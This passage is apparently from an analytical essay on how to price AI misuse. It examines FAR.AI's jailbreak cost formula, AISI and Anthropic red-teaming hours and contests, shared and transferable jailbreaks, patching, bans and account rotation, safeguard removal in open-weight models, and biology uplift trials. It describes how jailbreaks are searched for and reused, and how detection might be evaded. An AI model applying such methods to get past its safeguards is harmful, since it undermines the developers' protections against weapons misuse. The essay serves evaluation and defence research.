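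The formula also includes work that many attackers would skip. The 103 requests are the number needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one. Timm and colleagues tried a range of differences for the test to detect, which required between 21 and 441 requests, and the price changes roughly in proportion. But a criminal who wants one answer can stop after getting it and doesn't need to prove that the jailbreak is universal, so the formula may overestimate the price of that person's attack.

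In the report's own sensitivity tests, the price falls as the required success rate rises from 60% to 90%, so a more reliable jailbreak appears cheaper to find. One reason is that results vary less near 100%, so confirming the success rate takes fewer requests. The report's formula gives 142 requests for a 60% jailbreak and 25 for a 90% one.

### One set of tests, several prices

Timm and colleagues calculated FAR.AI's best-known prices, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, by dividing what they spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found (63 and 18, respectively), not by using this formula. Those figures imply that they spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

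Gemini's price per jailbreak is therefore 4.8 times Grok's, but not all of the difference reflects stronger safeguards. The same 1,000 combinations produced 3.5 times as many jailbreaks against Grok 4.5. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from higher spending on Gemini, presumably because its queries cost more. A developer could make its model look easier to break just by cutting its prices, and such cuts can be large. According to *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND, GPT-4.1 cost about a fifteenth as much to use as GPT-4 had in early 2023, for comparable performance on many benchmarks.

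The price per attack depends even more on how it is calculated than on the price of a query. For Grok 4.5 and cyberattacks, the same tests can give three different prices.

| Method | Price of one universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Total spending divided by jailbreaks found | $24 |
| Formula, with the eight-request screen | $206 |
| Formula, with the full 103-request test for every candidate | $954 |

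The lowest price appears in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, and the other two appear in an appendix to the technical report. The highest price is about 40 times the lowest.

Timm and colleagues justify the formula partly by pointing out that a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, not hundreds. That can't explain much of the gap between $24 and $206, because in a random search the first jailbreak costs about as much to find, on average, as any later one. The gap must come mainly from the formula's other assumptions, which include a longer test for candidates that pass the screen, a discount for jailbreaks that barely pass, and the correction for near-duplicates. The price rises from $206 to $954 if the attacker skips the screen, because the full test is then run on hundreds of hopeless candidates.

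The formula gives these prices for the two weaker models:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, without screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
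| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain if you divide spending by the number of attacks found, but by the formula it is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search found any. The same data therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which kind of harm Grok 4.5 guards against least well, depending on the method.

The announcement and later news coverage left out conditions attached to the study's prices. According to the announcement, $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew out harmful information in every domain tested. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Most of those found by random search were universal in only one, and none was universal in biology. Three days later, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported the results under the headline *Инструкция по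 созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for building a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars") (Antipov, 2026). The study gives no price for obtaining such instructions. Its closest figure is $136 for a jailbreak covering radiological and nuclear requests together, and the judges did not check whether the answers were correct.

### What "over $14,200" means

Timm and colleagues found no universal candidates for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they calculated a lower bound on the price. If at least three in every 1,000 candidates were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of them less than 5% of the time. They therefore took three in 1,000 as the highest plausible share and calculated the price from that.

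The resulting bound of $14,200 is the same for both of these models and, in biology, for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with or without the screen, so it can't show which of these models is hardest to break. One would expect the bounds to differ, since the formula depends on each model's prices and on the number of tests. The bound also applies only to an attacker with this pool of candidates, and someone has since found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

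The lack of universal jailbreaks found in biology may be partly due to errors by the automated judges. When FAR.AI compared its judges with human labels, it found that they had missed a third of the real successes in biology, against 11% in cyber. If they missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten of the expert's combinations reached the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, a price of "over $14,200" is weaker evidence of good safeguards in biology than in cyber. Missed successes also raise the other prices, which makes misuse look harder than it is.

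### Skill makes the price fall

The price of a search depends heavily on who chooses the combinations to try. The experienced red-teamer needed about one or two combinations for each universal jailbreak, while random search needed 16 or more. The red-teamer's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, although the red-teamer had not tailored them to any model or domain.

The formula has no term for skill, so an attack appears cheaper the more skill goes into it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the headline prices optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker, and warns that someone with real expertise could probably find far more ways in. That is right about the number of jailbreaks, but the low-effort attacker already has a finished toolkit, and the price leaves out the skill that went into building it.

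The announcement also says that a person could find some of the building blocks with about fifteen minutes of searching online. But Timm and colleagues also adapted and tested them, wrote software to combine them, and used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft test requests and marking schemes. The report lists eleven technical contributors, and none of the prices include their hours. The formula also doesn't account for banned accounts, although an ordinary customer who sent thousands of requests about weapons would probably lose a few.

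### Whether the ranking survives

FAR.AI accepts much of this. The announcement says its dollar figures show how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. Timm and colleagues argue that even for attackers without the toolkit, the prices still show which models are harder to break.

Their sensitivity tests support this within the range they cover. With no screen, the median price across the five domains is $925 for Grok 4.5 and $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a screen of three requests, it falls to $122 and $285. How the attacker tests candidates therefore changes the price by a factor of about 8 for Grok and 12 for Gemini. But Grok 4.5 remains the cheapest to attack at every setting, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other two models stay above $12,000.

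These tests vary the settings of the formula but not the kind of attack, which is always a fixed prompt. The kind of attack can change which model is harder to break. Of the two versions of Qwen3 4B, the safety-trained one was harder to break with templates but easier to break with a gradient-based search. A different attack seems unlikely to reverse the order of Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, because the gap between their prices is so wide, but it could easily reverse the order of two models with similar prices.

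A government choosing between models can make some use of the ranking. An analyst who needs to know whether a small group could afford an attack can't use the price without adding the toolkit's cost or establishing that the group could get one for free.

Newer models have test results but no comparable price. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon in its November 2026 reports. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 for Gemini 4 Neon. Calculating a price from those numbers would require the cost of an attempt and a value for the labour of the people who devised the attacks, which come from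 public red-teaming competitions.

### The price of removing an open-weight model's safeguards

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, including to make it stop refusing requests. Claims that this costs only a few dollars usually count only the rental of computer chips for one training run. That price can be accurate, but it leaves out failed runs, the collection of training examples, the time of someone who knows how to do the work, and testing whether the altered model has lost some of its abilities along with its refusals.

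Suppose a training run costs $5, and a specialist needs ten runs and 30 hours at $100 an hour to get a good result. The total is $50 for computing plus $3,000 for labor, or $3,050. If the specialist then publishes the altered model and 1,000 people download it, the average is $3.05 per person. "A few dollars" would describe both the final run and this average, but the specialist paid $3,050 and the people who downloaded the model paid nothing for the training.

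Sharing an attack on a downloadable model has more lasting effects than sharing a jailbreak for a hosted one. The developer of a hosted model can add a filter or ban an account, but no developer can change copies that people have already downloaded. The need for a large one-time effort may therefore do little to limit misuse once one person has done the work and published the result.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that this open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under a reusable attack that involves no training. For such a model, even an accurate retraining price would overstate the cost of bypassing the safeguards.

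The price of retraining a model does not include the computing an attacker needs to run it. Puri estimated that computing for several kinds of digital crime and manipulation, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri broke historical cases, including a disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum and a scam that cost companies millions of dollars, into pieces of text, images and audio that a model could generate. Puri measured how much computing each piece took on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and then ran repeated simulations that varied uncertain quantities, such as the length of a post or a voice message. Ten V100s would be enough for every campaign, even at the high estimate, and a buyer could get them second-hand on eBay for "mere thousands of dollars".

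The estimate may be too high, because Puri chose cautious assumptions and an attacker can reuse the same chips across campaigns. But it covers only hardware and leaves out payment for the people needed to open the accounts, choose the victims and collect the proceeds. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough to carry out such campaigns.

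## Expert hours, and what happens to them once an attack is shared

FAR.AI's prices cover the queries used to search for a jailbreak, but not the work of building the search tools. Other red teams measure people's time, usually in one of two ways. A small group of experts may attack a model until they find a universal jailbreak, then report how long it took. Or a developer may run a prize contest for a large group, end it on a fixed date and add up everyone's hours. The experts' figure covers one successful search, while the contest total also includes the hours of everyone who failed. If nobody wins, the total shows only that those participants could not find a universal jailbreak in that many hours.

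One tester can do in an hour what takes another many hours, as FAR.AI's experienced red-teamer showed by easily beating random search. To interpret a number of hours, a reader therefore needs to know who the testers were, what they already knew, what access they had, what they stood to win and what counted as success.

### Ten minutes against seven hours

The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert red-teamer needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and over 7 hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

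The testers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a flaw that was already public, and the 7 hours developing a new attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's work, Davies (2025) says that the testers already knew the public attack. Somebody else had done the fixed work for the earlier model, so the 10 minutes don't include it.

Nobody has published how long the public attack took to develop, and the comparison depends heavily on that time. If it took its inventor two hours, the time to discover a jailbreak rose 3.5-fold between the two models. If it took ten hours, the later model was quicker to break from scratch. The 40-fold figure is still correct for a skilled attacker who knew the public attacks when AISI ran its tests, but it doesn't show how much harder the safeguards had become to defeat without a public attack. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier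 AI Trends Report*, a shorter summary, gives the 40-fold rise in the time needed to find a jailbreak but omits that the first jailbreak was public.

Specialists worked these hours. Davies's team had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading developers, and neither figure includes that experience. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the 7-hour one. Both figures also cover only the time until the model complies, and AISI warns that compliance doesn't show whether the model's information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

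The time varies with the request, too. Davies reports that, on one model, the team needed about 5 hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A company's claim that this model withstood experts for hours and a social media post saying it broke in minutes could therefore both be true. Times also differ between providers, with some recent models taking about 30 minutes to break and others about 5 hours. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric".

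### Hours and prizes in Anthropic's contests

Anthropic has held several contests to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check conversations with its Claude models for help with weapons. In the first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the company invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win, a tester had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. None of the 183 people who took an active part over two months succeeded, according to Anthropic's announcement of the results, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

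Sharma and colleagues estimated the participants' hours from usage logs and calibrated the estimate with the participants' own reports. They arrived at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the announcement reflects the low, cautious end of that interval.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants got through all eight questions on the sixth and seventh days, but Anthropic accepted only one of their jailbreaks as universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

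The whole crowd spent 3,700 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, but the winning entry came from a team of two. Even working around the clock for a week, the pair could have spent at most 336 hours between them, and they probably spent far fewer. The pair's hours are the better guide to what an equally talented attacker would need. The crowd's total is closer to the effort of a sponsor who has to recruit many people because nobody knows in advance who will win.

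Prize money is an even worse measure of labour, because a criminal who hired people to find attacks would also have to pay those who failed. Anthropic's $55,000 is about $15 for each hour the crowd spent, and nearly everyone was paid nothing. At $100 an hour, the same time would have cost $370,000. In a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AISI in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to misbehave. They succeeded 62,000 times and shared $171,800, or less than $3 per success (Gray Swan, 2025).

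The public demo was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could have updated them as soon as it noticed a weakness.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four versions of the classifiers, with top payouts between $25,000 and $35,000. A jailbreak was counted as universal if it got the model to answer all eight test questions in half the detail of an unguarded model.

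| Version | Queries sent by testers | Universal jailbreaks found in the contest | Time reported by the finders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 4 | 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 1 | 100 hours |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 0 | none to report |
| Final version | 198,000 | 0 | none to report |

The average of 27 hours covers only the four searches that succeeded. For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues estimate 1,736 hours of work in total, which works out to about 114 queries an hour. If testers of the previous generation worked at the same pace, their 695,000 queries took about 6,100 hours, or roughly 1,500 for each universal jailbreak. That is a rough guess, since the pace may have differed, but it shows that counting all the testers' time can give a much higher figure than counting only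 the successful searches.

The result for the final version also depends on the definition of success. After 30 hours, one tester found an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions. FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak is 75%, or six of eight. Under that threshold, the headline might have been one universal jailbreak in 30 hours instead of none in 1,736.

Even under the stricter definition, finding no jailbreaks in 1,736 hours doesn't rule out a fairly affordable attack. If testers found them at random, averaging one every 580 hours, a contest of this length would still produce none about 5% of the time. At $100 an hour, 580 hours cost $58,000, which is too much for most lone criminals but well within the means of a rich organisation. The calculation assumes every hour is equally productive, so a group with better testers might need fewer hours.

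A contest can miss jailbreaks. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the contest found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, omits this and gives only the more reassuring result for the final version.

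Cunningham and colleagues mainly compare the versions by the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, because some versions were tested more than others. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five questions. Testers found a total of five in the version with two classifiers in sequence and one in the final version, which received about a third as many queries. The final version has the lower rate, but the numbers are too small to prove much. If both versions were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 48% chance of finding one or none in the final contest.

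For the last two versions, the organisers also changed the contest. They gave testers sample questions with the marking schemes, replaced half of the target questions, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that answered more of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the samples improved the submissions. Testers may therefore have achieved more per hour in the later contests, which would make the final version's record somewhat more impressive than it looks from the raw totals.

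### Comparing people with programs

Some recent results measure attacker effort in attempts instead of hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports how the model holds up against attackers that adjust their approach after each reply. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran this test without the filters that protect the model in its products. To compare the result with AISI's 7 hours, a reader would need to know how long an attempt takes, who or what makes it, and how much more work the filters would add.

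An appendix to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard such comparisons are even within one study. It compares people with an automated search in 29 scenarios where the attacker had to plant text that would make an AI agent do something its user hadn't asked for. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and succeeded in 69% of them. In the contest for people, at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

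That comparison gives people an advantage, because it treats hundreds of contestants as a single attacker and gives the search only one run. Even a group of weak attackers can look strong this way. If 200 people each have an independent 2% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them succeeds. Nasr and colleagues think the search would probably also do much better with several independent runs.

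Individual results look different. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is shaky, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Open contests attract beginners as well as experts, and some entrants submit the same thing repeatedly, perhaps with a script. Nasr and colleagues warn that most attempts may come from such people, so the average contestant's success rate would make the system look safer than it is. But the best contestant's result is weak evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do. The right comparison depends on the attacker in the threat model, and an open contest doesn't select for that kind of person.

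The number of attempts before the first success has a different problem, because an attempt takes much more of a person's time and attention when it is made by hand than when a program makes it. For example, a person might succeed on the 50th attempt after spending six minutes on each, while a program succeeds on the 800th after ten seconds on each. The program would need 16 times as many attempts, but it would finish in a little over two hours instead of five, and its owner could do something else in the meantime. As automated search replaces more expert labour, human hours will measure a shrinking part of the effort behind an attack.

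### What a copy costs

A person who receives a finished jailbreak faces only v, the per-use part of F/n + v, however long the search took. The finder may publish the jailbreak or sell it. If the search cost $24,200 and the finder sells copies to 40 people for $1,000 each, the $40,000 in sales more than covers the search, and each buyer pays about a 24th of what the search cost. A high search cost would deter these buyers only if nobody else were willing to pay it up front.

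A jailbreak may also work on a newer model than the one it was made for. In FAR.AI's tests for *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request that the researchers made directly. But a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on 100% of the test requests, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers estimated that reusing it took about 15 minutes of effort.

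They also used two other attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes and worked on 99.6% of requests. FAR.AI attributes all of these results to "low-skill attackers". This is convincing for the copied jailbreak, which anyone could paste in, but less so for the other two, because the people who spent 45 and 150 minutes on them were security researchers. The methods may need no advanced knowledge, but somebody new to jailbreaking could take much longer to think of them.

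On a model this weak, copying saves a skilled person only about half an hour. It saves far more on a well-defended model. If someone published the jailbreak that took 100 hours to find in Anthropic's contest, and a reader could apply it in 15 minutes, the reader would spend 1/400 of the time the finder did. Better safeguards therefore make each shared jailbreak more valuable to the people who receive it. Similarly, if the 7-hour attack on AISI's second model became public and the developer did nothing, the next expert might again need only 10 minutes.

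Many attacks stop working when the model changes. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15–50% of attacks on AI agents carry over to other models. Those rates are still high enough to be useful to someone who has collected many attacks. If ten old attacks each have an independent 15% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 80%. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, since a safeguard that stops one attack often stops similar ones.

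### Patching, bans and detection

A developer that hosts its own model can fix the weakness behind a shared jailbreak, so that existing copies stop working and someone has to pay for another search. If each search costs $24,200 and each jailbreak lasts a month, a year of continuous access costs $290,400. Without fixes, it would cost $24,200 plus the small cost of each use.

The yearly figure is probably too high, because an attacker may be able to alter the old jailbreak instead of starting again. FAR.AI's researchers did this with much of the material in their toolkit. A fix also doesn't affect anyone who already has the answers they wanted.

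*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several measures of this kind. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which makes a repeat of the DeepSeek case less likely, and has a team on call around the clock to investigate new ones. It also looks for misuse after the fact and makes the model refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got through, but this figure covers only the model's refusals, and an attacker would also face the filters.

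Bans and stricter limits raise the effort of each use, even for someone who got the jailbreak for free. If each request costs $0.50, a replacement account costs $20, and the developer bans an account after ten harmful requests, replacing accounts raises the cost per request to $2.50. A person who needs 200 answers would go through 20 accounts and pay $500 instead of $100.

That expense might stop a bored teenager, but it would hardly trouble a serious group, and someone who needs only five answers would never be banned. But the attacker also has to set up each account without linking it to the last, and every ban gives the developer a chance to study the conversations, find the jailbreak and fix it. Detection can therefore make an attack stop working sooner for everyone who has a copy.

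Detection also makes the first search harder, which contest hours usually don't reflect. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from testers whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the free access for something else. On an ordinary account, that many refusals could attract attention. Anthropic says that outside the demo it could monitor and investigate people who repeatedly set off its classifiers. A real attacker would have to search more slowly or spread the work over many accounts, so contest hours may understate the effort of finding a jailbreak in secret.

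None of these measures works on a downloaded model, where the attacker can also switch off any additional monitoring, as AISI points out. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service. The company could still block the shared jailbreak there, but people running their own copies of the model can keep using the jailbreak.

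## Biology: what controlled trials show about the skill and labour still needed

A shared jailbreak can save its next user hundreds of hours in getting a model to answer, but someone making a biological weapon would still have to do the laboratory work. For years, most claims about how much AI helps with that work came from tests done outside a laboratory. Since late 2025, several groups have published trials in which beginners attempt biology tasks with and without AI models.

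### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group has only the internet. Researchers assign people at random because those who choose to use AI may also be more diligent or better at science, which would make the models look more useful than they are. The trial needs a control group because people can already learn a lot of biology online, so a beginner who succeeds with a model might have succeeded using YouTube instead.

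Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. They learn more about misuse when that task is closer to the real one.

Question-and-answer tests are much cheaper than controlled trials, and models do very well on them. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the expert who wrote each question had already noticed that an experiment was going wrong, worked out which details mattered and described them in the right technical terms. The test also has an answer key, so nobody has to decide whether to trust the model's advice or carry it out. Participants in a trial must do all of this themselves.

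### Tacit knowledge and the horsepox virus

Much of the skill that question-and-answer tests miss is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, distinguish between muscle memory, judgement that experts could write down but usually haven't, and knowledge spread across a team. They also estimate how long a beginner needs to acquire different laboratory skills.

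| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to other equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

The reported cost of an experiment usually leaves out this learning. In 2016, David Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. The team published the work in 2018. News reports put the cost at about $100,000 and the time at about half a year, and people have since cited those figures as evidence that making a pox virus is cheap. But Evans had studied pox viruses for decades, and the team used a technique his laboratory had developed years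 earlier.

If a newcomer needed ten years of training to do the same, at 2,000 hours a year and $100 an hour, that would add $2 million, or twenty times the quoted price. Evans's laboratory had already spread the effort of training over many other projects, so $100,000 is a reasonable estimate of what the virus cost that laboratory but a poor guide to what it would cost anyone else. A newcomer might need less than ten years, since they could follow the published paper instead of inventing every step.

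Tacit knowledge is also harder to share than a jailbreak. A thousand people can copy a prompt in an afternoon, but each of them would have to learn laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive. Sharing therefore reduces the effort per person much less for laboratory work than for jailbreaking, unless models can teach those skills or make them unnecessary.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. It assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in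 total) over eight weeks in summer 2025.

The five tasks represented stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the last task was measuring RNA. Participants got goals but no instructions. They had to work out which equipment to use and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

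The main result was that four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four. Active Site's summary gives the rates for each task.

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
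| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Some results suggest that models helped modestly. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates on that task narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models raise success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report,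 because they added the analysis after seeing how few people finished the tasks.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models, or about 21, would complete the core tasks, but only four did. The trial can't rule out a moderate effect, however. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8%.

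The successes were also concentrated in a few people. Participants had to pass the cell task before attempting virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production had completed the core sequence. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, about 3% of the model group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual rates were two to three times as high, which suggests that some participants were much better at laboratory work than others.

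That makes the labour hard to express as one number, as with the jailbreak contests. Participants attended 37 sessions on average and spent about 22,600 hours in total, or roughly 2,500 hours for every person who completed the core tasks. The nine people who did so each spent at most 156 hours, including time on the other two tasks. A group that could spot talented beginners in advance would need close to 156 hours per success, but otherwise it might have to train 17 people to get one who succeeds.

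The success rates, though low, may still overstate what participants could do, because the researchers lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of what they had planned. They made this change after the trial, but before learning who had been in which group.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation for the result is that beginners lacked the manual skill to use good advice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory technique better by watching. But the logs also show that the models often gave bad advice, especially about which pieces of DNA to use.

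Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how much of the failure on the DNA task was due to each cause. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. They sorted the group of 77 by what people actually did in their last attempt:

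| Outcome on the DNA task, model group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong DNA or the wrong method | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The largest group failed on planning, which someone can do entirely on a computer. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded, raising the group's success rate from 16% to 32%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who got the plan right may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the case for treating the trial as a measure of manual skill. The trial partly measured the quality of mid-2025 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and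 handle badly written prompts better.

The remaining 17 people had a model, a workable plan, a stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts, but still did not succeed within eight weeks, which is evidence that skill matters too.

Jia and colleagues believe the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so they think biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as a barrier. The Active Site results support this view for some skills. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, although the researchers had expected beginners to find that task hard. The results for DNA assembly and virus production support the view less, since more than four in five people failed at each.

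### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial that points in a similar direction. The researchers asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a three-day procedure. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an older model than those in the Active Site trial.

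On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. A chemical test found the protein in samples from three people who had used ChatGPT and two who hadn't. Someone could therefore report that AI tripled the success rate, based on the first attempt, or that it helped one more person succeed, based on either of the later results.

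Neither would mean much with ten participants. If four people were going to finish on the first attempt with or without ChatGPT, there would be a 26% chance of at least three of them being in the ChatGPT group. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. That probably narrowed the gap between the groups, and it means the trial doesn't show how many people would have finished without the experts.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The version used in the main trial seemed to fix this, but participants complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work, and success rates don't measure that kind of labour.

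### Trials on a computer

Beginners gain much more from models when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 biology novices problems from eight test sets. Ten from non-technical fields answered the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer coding and design tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

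In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were roughly 3.4 times as accurate as novices without them, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. On a set of difficult virology questions, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts without models scored 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four test sets with expert scores.

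A beginner who gets 17% of answers right still has to work out which ones are right. When participants using models said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. On many of the test sets, models did better alone than with a novice, so some participants were overruling correct answers or failing to get them from the model.

Models gave no advantage on the long virology design task, where people with models scored 53% and people without scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that described the method. They think this left the models with less to contribute, because participants only had to read the paper instead of searching for the information. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help. If their explanation is right,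 a good part of the uplift on other tasks may come from saving people time in finding the right source.

Almost 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. That goes further than their evidence, because the participants were answering test questions and some, though beginners in biology, had experience in evaluating or prompting models.

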